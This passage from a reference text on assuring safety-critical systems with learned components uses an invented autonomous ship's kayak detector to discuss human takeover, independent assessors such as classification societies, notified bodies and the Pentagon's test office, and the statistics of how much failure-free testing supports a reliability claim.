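Replays often give a range instead of a clear answer. Suppose the officer takes over 12 times during stage 3, and the team replays each takeover 50 times. In eight cases, the system passes safely in every run. In one, it always comes too close, and in the other three the result depends on what the other vessel does. The team should report between one and four probable failures. If 10 of the 50 runs for one takeover end badly, that means a 20 percent chance of failure only if the simulated movements occur about as often as they would at sea.

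Replays also need detailed records. IMO asks for logs that can restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions where applicable. A log of only the ship's position and speed would not let engineers restart the software from the state it was in.

### What the MASS Code expects of people

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) expects the people managing an autonomous ship to understand its outputs, check its decisions and intervene when required. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions. One human master must be responsible for the ship at any given time, and must be on board if anyone else is.

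People taking control should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. IMO does not specify how long "ample time" is, so the builder of the invented ship has to justify its 60 seconds to the flag state.

Under some provisions, companies should design watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive, and crew numbers should allow for fatigue and rest. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. If a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authority may need to review the approval. This is a sensible precaution, because people did much worse with three vessels in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues.

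A critic could object that these rules assume an alertness that declines over long, uneventful trials. Stage 3 takes about four hours a day for three months. If the system meets its pass mark, the officer will see it miss a kayak on a collision course about once every 20,000 hours, which is too rare for anyone to stay fully prepared for, even if the rules require it.

This objection is largely right, although other traffic gives the officer some reason to keep looking out. It also affects the earlier risk estimate, which assumed that the officer catches nine out of ten of the system's misses. If the officer catches only half, the chance that both miss the same kayak during stage 3 rises from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 110.

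### Keeping supervision effective

Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, among other changes, to record events and help keep watch. If two supervisors each independently overlook one danger in ten, both will overlook only one in 100. In practice, they may face the same glare, or each may assume that the other is watching. On the ship, one officer could watch the sea while the other watches the display, making them less likely to make the same mistake.

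Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a break after two. This should reduce tiredness, but it would not have saved Herzberg, because the Tempe supervisor had been driving for about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

Attention monitoring fits that case better. Uber's new cameras sound a chime and send a report to a manager when the supervisor looks away for several seconds. The Tempe supervisor had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, so the cameras could have detected the problem early. Gaze is less useful to monitor on a ship, where an officer has good reasons to look down at the radar. The builder could instead have the officer report every small craft in sight for the lookout's log, which would keep the officer looking.

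Automatic fallback reduces the need for a quick human response. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car gives a driver who may have been asleep 30 seconds to take over, then stops. The invented ship could slow to 4 knots if the officer does not answer an alert within 30 seconds. In the motorboat example, 150 seconds would remain at that point. Slowing would extend this to about 214 seconds if the ship slowed instantly, but a real ship would gain less time.

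An automatic response can also cause harm if it reacts to false alarms, which is why Uber had delayed the brakes. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

A fallback works only if something detects the danger. Volvo's braking system could provide a separate check because it had its own sensors and software for recognising pedestrians. The invented ship's radar cannot provide that check for a kayak, so if the cameras miss one, no alert sounds and the ship does not slow down. The officer on board is then the kayaker's only protection, which is a good reason to keep the watches short.

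## Independent observers and assessors

In the hypothetical cargo ship trial, the officer on the bridge works for the owner and the engineers who count the missed kayaks work for the builder, so they all want the trial to succeed. High-risk industries therefore bring in an independent assessor, a person or body outside the development team that judges the evidence. But people also call outsiders "independent" when they only watch a test, so a reader can easily assume that a system was approved when its test was only observed.

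### Watching, repeating, judging and refusing

A witness watches a test and confirms that it happened as the test report describes. She needs advance notice of the dates, a place on board, a view of the system's display and a copy of the approved procedure, so she can tell when the crew departs from it. She should also choose which runs to attend. Suppose the builder wrongly recorded three of the 100 approaches in stage 2 as successes. A witness who attends ten approaches picked at random has a 27 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three, but her chance may be zero if the builder picks the ten.

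Another outsider may repeat the test. This requires the same version of the software, the ship or a good simulator, and preferably the outsider's own test material. Rerunning the builder's recordings can reveal scoring mistakes, but it takes new recordings to reveal that a system was tuned to the old ones. A short repeat is a weak check on a failure rate. If the system misses five kayaks in 100, a repeat of 20 approaches has a 36 percent chance of showing no misses.

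An assessor decides whether the evidence supports the claim. She may never board the ship, but she needs the concept of operations, the hazard analysis, the software's change history and every result, including those from abandoned runs. She also needs time to question the engineers. She might notice that every dummy kayak was orange and ask whether the system can detect a grey one, which a witness could fail to ask even after seeing the kayaks 100 times.

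Someone must have the power, under a law or a contract, to refuse to let an AI system be used. Otherwise the developer can ignore even an excellent assessment. The person who holds this power needs a trustworthy assessment before the schedule makes refusal impractical, and must be protected from losing their job for refusing.

One body often does several of these jobs. A surveyor may watch a sea trial, judge the report and issue the certificate on the flag state's behalf. Combining the jobs saves time, but the approval documents should still record who did each one.

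### Independence by degree

IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, does not demand an outside company for every assessment. As ABB explains, it ties the assessor's independence to the consequences of failure or to the required SIL, and also to the stage of the project. The 2010 edition has a table of minimum levels, which Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces. It amounts to this:

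| Required level | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person |
| SIL 2 | A separate person or, in harder cases, a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department or, in harder cases, a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

An assessor may be a separate person with no direct responsibility for the work under assessment, a separate department with no responsibility for it, or a separate organisation that also has its own management and resources. A more independent assessor is more likely to be needed when the team has little experience of similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. A learned component usually meets all of these conditions, so its builder should expect to need a more independent assessor.

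The organisation can be part of the same company as the developers. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* cites a note in the standard that lets a large company use an internal body, provided that its management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small company may have to hire outsiders even when it needs only a separate person. The process industry's own standard, IEC 61511, is looser. According to ABB, it does not base the required independence on the consequences or the SIL, so a chemical company has to decide early which standard it will follow.

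On the invented ship, the kayak function reached only the SIL 1 range, even with the officer's help. At that level, the standard would accept one engineer from another of the builder's projects as the assessor. That seems like too little independence for a new kind of component that protects people outside the ship, because the engineer's next promotion depends on the same managers who want the ship delivered. Even the strictest grade, which requires a separate organisation, can be met by a consultancy that the builder chooses, pays and can replace next year.

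### Classification surveyors

Under the MASS Code, a ship's safety certificate comes from the flag state or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. For provisional certificates, however, IMO names only the flag state's administration as the issuer. This division is sensible because the public faces the most uncertainty during testing.

Surveyors continue to check a ship after it receives its first certificate. At the initial survey, they fully inspect and test the autonomous functions and the link to any control centre ashore. At annual and intermediate surveys, they may also inspect records of how the systems have been operating, so an outsider could read the ship's log of takeovers every year. But if the owner keeps electronic records only for the 30-day minimum, the detailed data would cover just one month of the year. The flag state could require longer storage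 as a condition of approval.

The applicant must also agree the evaluation criteria, and a plan for assessing them, with the flag state. This helps prevent a builder from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But the Code states only that third-party verification "should be considered" when reviewing test progress, so a builder can consider it, decide against it and still comply. The flag state then has to rely on the builder's account of the tests, unless it sends its own people or insists on an outside verifier.

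### The Lloyd's Register trial of Orca AI

In 2026 Lloyd's Register assessed Orca AI's commercial detection system on a working ship. The system uses daylight and thermal cameras on top of the bridge to detect and classify objects and estimate their distance. It only advises the crew and does not steer. WorkBoat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems* describes the trial, held on a small container ship during a five-day, 828-nautical-mile voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta via Montenegro.

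Han Beng Koe, a ship performance specialist at Lloyd's Register, sailed as the onboard assessor. The team made 98 observations, 63 percent of them in congested conditions. They made observations about every 30 minutes in open water and every five minutes in heavy traffic. They compared the system's detections with radar, the identification signals that ships broadcast, and what people saw from the bridge. They also asked the crew how usable the system was.

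The published results are 739 relevant targets, 635 correct detections, 94 percent precision, 98.6 percent recall and no downtime. These figures are inconsistent. If the system detected 635 of 739 real targets, its recall was 86 percent. The account presents 635 out of 739 as the precision, but that is also 86 percent. With 635 detections, a recall of 98.6 percent would mean about nine missed targets, while a total of 739 would mean 104. The team may have excluded some targets for a good reason, such as being out of range, but the account gives no such explanation. An assessor would draw very different conclusions from nine misses than from 104.

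Another problem is that the list of real targets came partly from the Orca AI system's own screen and recordings. Any object that the radar, the people and the system all missed would not be on the list, so the recall figure could be too high. A stricter trial would place objects in known positions, as in stage 2 of the invented ship's trials, or have a lookout record every sighting without looking at the system's display. Observations were five minutes apart, so the 739 targets may also include the same vessel more than once.

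Some of the strongest claims come from the seller. Dor Raviv, Orca AI's chief technology officer, says the technology is already delivering measurable value, and that its use on more than 1,200 vessels is evidence of better decisions and safer navigation. Use on that many vessels does not establish either, and the published results contain no comparison of crews' decisions with and without the system. Koe is more careful, saying that the trial gave a clear indication of the technology's performance potential.

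Even with these gaps, the trial was better than many product demonstrations. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, put its own specialist on a real ship to watch the system and helped to evaluate it using precision and recall instead of a general impression. The account does not mention a repeat trial, an agreed pass mark or a certificate that Lloyd's Register could have withheld. Lloyd's Register also ran workshops to help Orca AI collect and use crew feedback, so it was advising the company as well as assessing its product.

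### European notified bodies

In the European Union, some products cannot legally be sold until a notified body has assessed and approved them. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national government has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, but the notified body can still block the sale by refusing approval.

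The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes an outside assessment mandatory for a short list of higher-risk products. The list includes safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning, when they ensure a safety function. It also includes machines with such a system built in, although the assessment then covers only that system. Manufacturers of some other dangerous machines can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, which are European standards written to match the law, but makers of learned safety components do not have that option.

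The notified body may examine a sample of the product and its design, approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check the machine itself if the manufacturer builds only one. Examining a sample suits an ordinary guard or switch. For a machine-learning component, an assessor might prefer to audit the quality system as well, because the training data and the rules for retraining affect every later version.

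A factory robot might use a camera to stop its arm when a person comes near. If a learned component recognises the person and triggers the stop, it ensures a safety function and could need assessment by a notified body. If the learned component only helps the robot pick up parts and a conventional light curtain stops the arm, the learned component falls outside this category. Designers therefore have a commercial reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, and doing so is often good engineering too.

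The term *self-evolving* is awkward because a manufacturer might argue that a model trained once and then frozen no longer evolves, and so does not need outside assessment. That reading would exempt most of the learned components now in industrial use, although a frozen model that fails to recognise a crouching worker is just as dangerous as one that keeps learning. A manufacturer who plans to rely on this reading should get advice before building the machine.

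The 2026 Digital Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk AI in a separate law, the EU's AI Act, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This does not give machine builders extra time to arrange a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation has its own requirement for one. Neither the invented ship nor a weapon would need this assessment, because the Machinery Regulation excludes seagoing vessels and military equipment.

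### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it paid and managed the employees who did this work.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail surface about four times as far as first planned. The FAA staff responsible for judging the system's safety did not get a full account of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

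Investigators for the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of problems and did not pass them on. They also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers. The FAA could refuse approval throughout, but it used that power badly because it was judging an outdated description of the software and because its own experts could not always get their objections accepted.

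The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees long before the 737 MAX, and flying became extremely safe over the same decades. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any outsider could. These are good reasons to delegate routine checks, such as whether a bracket meets a known strength requirement, but much weaker reasons to delegate checks of new software that can move the controls without the pilot's command. If the builder of the invented ship changed its system after the flag state's review to allow turns twice as sharp, the flag state would need to reopen the review, however minor the change looked to the builder.

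### The Titan submersible

The *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, had no comparable outside check. The American company OceanGate used it to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people on board. No classification society had approved the vessel. OceanGate had publicly defended operating without this approval, arguing that outside bodies took too long to understand new designs and that operators' mistakes caused most accidents.

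The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation called the deaths preventable in its August 2025 report. It named OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main contributing factors. Sensors on the hull recorded strain and noise, but sensors give little protection if the only people who read them have customers waiting for the next dive. After a dive in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang and the strain readings changed. The company kept using the hull without properly investigating.

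OceanGate also had a critic on its own staff. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, objected to the hull in 2018, and the company fired him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but the dives continued. The Coast Guard found that the whistleblower process was ineffective and that the threat of dismissal discouraged people at the company from raising safety concerns. An internal assessor whom the chief executive can fire is not independent enough for the job.

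OceanGate's complaint about delay had some basis, because classification rules grow out of experience with older designs, and a classification society may need years to work out how to judge a new material. When a society lacks rules for carbon-fibre hulls, though, the sensible response is more testing at depth with nobody inside. Classification would not have guaranteed that *Titan*'s hull was sound, but it would probably have put the strain readings in front of someone who did not need the next dive to go ahead.

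### The Pentagon's test office

Congress designed the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to be hard to silence. It created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The Director sits outside the acquisition chain, whose officials buy weapons and have to defend their budgets and schedules. The law lets the Director give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval (GovInfo).

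The services' operational test agencies run the tests, and the office judges their plans and results. DoD does not allow a programme on the office's oversight list to begin an operational test until the Director has approved the test plan and resources. The Director must also agree to changes. The office can have representatives on site, but a test leader who cannot reach them in time may go ahead with a changed test and tell the Director afterwards. If the testers lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement.

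These powers give the Director strong control over the test. The Director reports to the Secretary, Congress and the official who decides on production, but that official can still buy the weapon despite a bad report. The Director's influence therefore depends on having enough experts to find the faults and enough standing to make others listen.

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts described at the start of this reference. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, spoke of placing greater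 trust in the combatant commands. That November, Hegseth gave a broader justification, quoted by Military Times: "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

Hegseth's argument deserves an answer, because slow testing can also harm people. If soldiers wait two extra years for a device that would detect drones, some of them may die without it. Skipping tests to field a weapon sooner makes sense if the weapon is sound, or if soldiers at least know its faults. Otherwise, it moves the risk from the acquisition office to the battlefield, where a fault does more harm.

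Figures for the size of the cut differ depending on whether they count authorised posts or actual staff. Authorised civilian posts fell by 76 percent, but many of the old posts were vacant. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the order, including 12 from the military, and a defence official put the staff cut at more than half.

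GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the cuts. Remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. There were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly four after the partial recovery to 45 posts, even though the list of programmes was shorter. The order to end contractor support also cut staff off from test data for about two months because an outside research institute held the data, which shows that assessors who rely on data held elsewhere can lose access without anyone openly refusing it.

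GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times reports that the office built up new units for cyber and space but closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, among other subjects. The cut also removed the senior civilian deputies, whose rank, equivalent to a two-star general's, had given them standing with the services' acquisition officials. A more junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a weapon is not ready.

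Fast-track programmes get even less oversight. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding equipment quickly. Some of its staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid legally required tests. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

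Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have led the criticism. In October 2025 they called the cuts "dangerous" and warned of weaker oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, they wrote that the department had still given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and they asked for the studies behind the cuts and the claimed savings.

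The evidence of harm from the cuts is still indirect. GAO relied mainly on staff of the test office that Hegseth cut, who have an interest in its size. No cases of harm have been confirmed, but that would also be expected if the critics were right, because a smaller test office finds fewer faults. The department could strengthen its position by publishing the internal review it relied on.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

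Shipowners pay classification societies, manufacturers pay notified bodies, and BMT sells the MASS SEAS simulator tests. The customer usually chooses the assessor as well. An assessor known for refusals may lose business to one that is easier to satisfy, even if nobody takes a bribe. But a classification society that approves bad ships damages the reputation its business depends on, and a government can withdraw its recognition of the society.

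Publicly funded assessors depend on the government for money instead of the maker. The Pentagon's test office takes no money from weapons companies, yet the Secretary of Defense, whose department buys the weapons, could cut most of the office's authorised posts with a two-page memo. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. This requirement is a useful protection, but Congress still has to enforce it.

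For the invented ship, the flag state could choose the assessor from an approved list, and the builder could pay a fixed fee in advance that would be the same whether the ship passed or failed. The builder could not dismiss the assessor after a bad finding, and the assessor could not also sell the builder advice on how to pass. This arrangement would cost more than using the builder's usual consultant, and on a small coast with few specialists, the approved list might include only two assessors.

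Even an honest assessor may have no right to publish the results. A builder has a fair claim to keep its designs secret, and a navy has good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses. The Pentagon cited concerns about revealing weaknesses in 2026, when it took its test office's annual reports off its public website. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Pentagon-issued card to open the reports, including those that had been public for years.

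Hiding old reports does little to address the worry about AI tools, which is plausible because software can combine scattered facts much faster than a human analyst. Anyone who wanted the reports could have copied them already, and the watchdog group POGO keeps an archive online. Warren and Norcross argue that the removal conceals what the public needs to know about expensive weapons. They cite a law that requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, but this law protects Congress's access more clearly than the public's.

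A builder could publish a lot about a commercial system without revealing its design. For a trial like the one on the container ship, the useful facts are the pass mark, the number of separate vessels, how the team determined what was actually there, and the distance and conditions of every miss. A contract signed before the trial should give the assessor the right to publish these facts even if the system fails.

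### Can assessors judge a learned component?

An assessor who is free from pressure may still lack the knowledge to find a fault. A surveyor who can spot a bad weld has probably never had to ask whether images from the same voyage appear in both the training and test data. A machine-learning specialist would ask that at once, but might not know that a late turn towards the wrong side can confuse another captain. Assessing the invented ship requires both experts, and preferably a statistician to explain how little 100 approaches can prove.

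The Pentagon wants its test planning teams to include experts in autonomy, AI and statistics where appropriate, as well as users and safety officers. Its rules also require programme managers to appoint a trusted agent, who helps identify the datasets for independent tests of AI systems. Because the manager who appoints the agent also runs the programme under test, the testers need a way to add data that neither the manager nor the agent has chosen.

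The IMO asks for software that outsiders can audit, including its methods and data sources. An auditor could not tell from a neural network's parameters why it overlooked a grey kayak, but might learn from the records of how its makers collected and labelled their images that none of the images included one.

An assessor of a learned component therefore needs, above all, to be able to run the system on new material. Reviewing documents cannot replace this, because the component's written specification is incomplete. The assessor of the invented ship could borrow ten kayaks from a rental shop, including faded and badly patched ones, and photograph them from the builder's ship at dawn, at noon and in rain. The builder would not see the pictures until the system had given its answers. Outside evaluators at AI laboratories need the same kind of access, as does any surveyor who has to sign off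 on a camera system trained to recognize boats.

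## How much testing is enough

A statistician can calculate how strong the evidence is from the 100 approaches in stage 2 of the hypothetical ship's trial, and how many more approaches the builder would need. Trials can provide evidence that the ship meets its pass mark of one miss in 100 approaches, but not that a system meets the very low accident rates that high-risk industries require.

### What a run without failures proves

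A demand is one occasion when a system has to act, such as one approach to a kayak. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim that the failure probability is below p keeps testing until this chance is small. If C is the confidence she wants, written as a fraction, the chance must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

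n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the answer is 298.1, so she needs 299 clean demands.

For a system that works continuously, she counts hours instead. If it fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. The required time is −ln(1 − 0.95), which is about 3, divided by the target failure rate.

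*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" means a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is good enough. The test also rejects many good systems. A detector that misses one kayak in 1,000 is ten times better than the ship's pass mark, but has only a 74 percent chance of completing 299 approaches without a miss. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to miss no more than about one in 5,800.

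### What one failure costs

If a failure occurs, the tester can still make the same claim, but only after a longer test. The test must be long enough that the chances of seeing no failures, one failure, and so on up to the number that occurred add up to no more than 5 percent.

| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands | 29 demands | 46 | 61 |
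| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Fewer than 1 per million hours | 3.0 million hours | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

She has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test. Suppose the builder plans 299 approaches with no misses allowed, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473 approaches with one miss allowed. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 100 can now pass either way, so its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. It rises further if the builder keeps extending the test after every miss.

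### The numbers for the invented ship

If the ship completes all 100 approaches in stage 2 without a miss, the team can claim a miss rate below about 3 in 100. With the two misses that the exit conditions allow, the team can only claim a rate below about 6 in 100. To support the pass mark, the team needs 299 approaches without a miss. At four a day, this would take about 75 days, which is expensive but possible.

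The builder estimated that the system and the officer together would fail to avoid a kayak once in 200,000 hours. Showing this directly would take about 600,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 68 years of continuous operation. If the 360 hours of stage 3 pass without a failure, they support only a claim of less than one failure every 120 hours.

### The classic results

Two 1993 papers made this argument about software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

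Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

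Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output most versions agree on. This works very well if the versions fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that versions almost never fail together would take longer than anyone can test.

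Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees a system run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. If the ship completed stage 3 without a failure, this assessor would give it an even chance of getting through the next 360 hours.

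They still saw a reason for strict targets, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also accepted that building very reliable software may be possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, but operators knew this only after years of use.

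*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same mathematics to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would require 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

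The 275 million miles often quoted as the distance needed to prove that the cars are safer than human drivers is a lower limit, for a fleet that kills nobody. If the cars really were 20 percent safer, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than people do.

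At the same speed, a fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about 46 days. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has already made most of the decision that the test was supposed to inform. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem as circular, because the uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove it.

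### Three assumptions that learned components break

All these figures assume that test conditions match real use, that demands are independent, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption is harder to justify when the system has learned components.

*Matching conditions.* Suppose the ship's detector misses one kayak in 1,000 in ordinary light and one in five against low sun. If 1 percent of the test approaches are into low sun, the average miss rate is about 3 in 1,000, and the detector has a 41 percent chance of passing the 299-approach test. If the owner then schedules evening voyages with 20 percent of approaches into low sun, the ship will miss one kayak in 25. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies only to the environment where it was measured, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. The warning matters more for a detector that is weak in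 conditions its training images don't cover well.

*Independence.* Suppose the team uses ten dummy kayaks about 30 times each, and the detector either always sees a particular dummy or always misses it. The team has effectively tested ten demands instead of 299, and ten clean demands rule out only miss rates above 26 percent. Real detectors are less consistent, so the effective number of demands lies between ten and 299. Salako and Zhao model this problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) by giving a system a separate probability of failing again immediately after a failure.

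The count of failure-free tests is valid only if the system doesn't change. Retraining produces a different component, so strictly the count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only evidence against such damage is another long run without failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually have some evidence before they start, such as simulation results, design reviews and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but the usual methods require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all of those probabilities, yet they can determine the answer when a test produces few or no failures.

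In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Zhao and colleagues use two main quantities: an engineering goal ε, which is the failure probability the designers aimed for, and θ, the assessor's confidence before the test that they achieved it. Many complete sets of beliefs fit these two numbers, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

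After a clean run, the least favourable case is easy to describe. If the system is good, it only just meets the goal. If it is bad, it is only just worse than the claim p, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. Her confidence that the failure probability is no more than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the ship, p is one in 100. Suppose the builder aimed for one in 1,000 and the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that it succeeded. She reaches 95 percent confidence after 83 clean approaches, which would fit into stage 2. If she starts at 50 percent, she needs 326, and if she starts at 10 percent, she needs 569. Both are more than the 299 from the ordinary formula. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues replace the 275 million miles with 69 million for an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence and 476 million for one with 10 percent.

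The 90 percent confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent therefore requires eight earlier detectors, all shown to have met a comparable goal. Few builders of learned components have such a record. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simple safety subsystem instead, because engineers can verify it by conventional means.

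Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the assessor also believes that no detector of this kind can miss fewer than one kayak in 10,000. If the detector misses once, she needs 539 approaches in total instead of 83. The increase is large because a sceptic can argue that a good detector would almost never have missed, so the miss is strong evidence that this one is bad.

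*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the type of failure also matters. In its example, a self-driving car's monitor can either miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. Recording the two types separately makes no difference as long as nothing fails. After one failure of a known type, an assessor who can set a minimum only for the total failure rate loses all confidence, and no number of failure-free runs restores it. An assessor with evidence for a minimum rate of each type can regain confidence.

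If the log records only that "a failure" happened, the same assessor's calculation gives a finite number of clean runs. The result looks better only because the log omits what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad warn that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when people try to use it cautiously. The ship's log should therefore distinguish missed kayaks from false alarms.

Conservative inference can also carry some evidence over to a new version. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If she is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than version A needed.

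### Extending use as evidence grows

Testers can also accept some uncertainty temporarily if they limit how much depends on the system. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system in steps, keeping the risk acceptable at each step and using safe operation as evidence for taking a larger one.

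As a simplified example, suppose the ship's team is 90 percent sure that the system and officer together have a negligible chance of failing, and has no idea how often they would fail otherwise. Before any sailing, the team cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of failure in the first period, however short. But a very unreliable system and officer would fail early, so a clean record makes very high failure rates unlikely. After 360 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next 360 hours is at most 2.6 percent, whatever the unknown failure rate. For the next 36 hours, it is at most 0.4 percent.

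The risk limit depends on how long the next step is compared with the record so far. A team that doubles its total hours at each step accepts a risk of up to 2.6 percent each time, while a team that adds a tenth accepts much less risk per step but takes longer. The first step is still the most dangerous, so it needs guard boats, dummies and low speed. The method also limits only the risk per step. If ten owners each take a 2.6 percent risk with their own ships, the chance that at least one has a failure is about 23 percent.

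### Accelerated testing

Testers can get more evidence per hour by running tests faster or by choosing harder cases. Running tests faster helps most with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. But a flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real use. Testers also have to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

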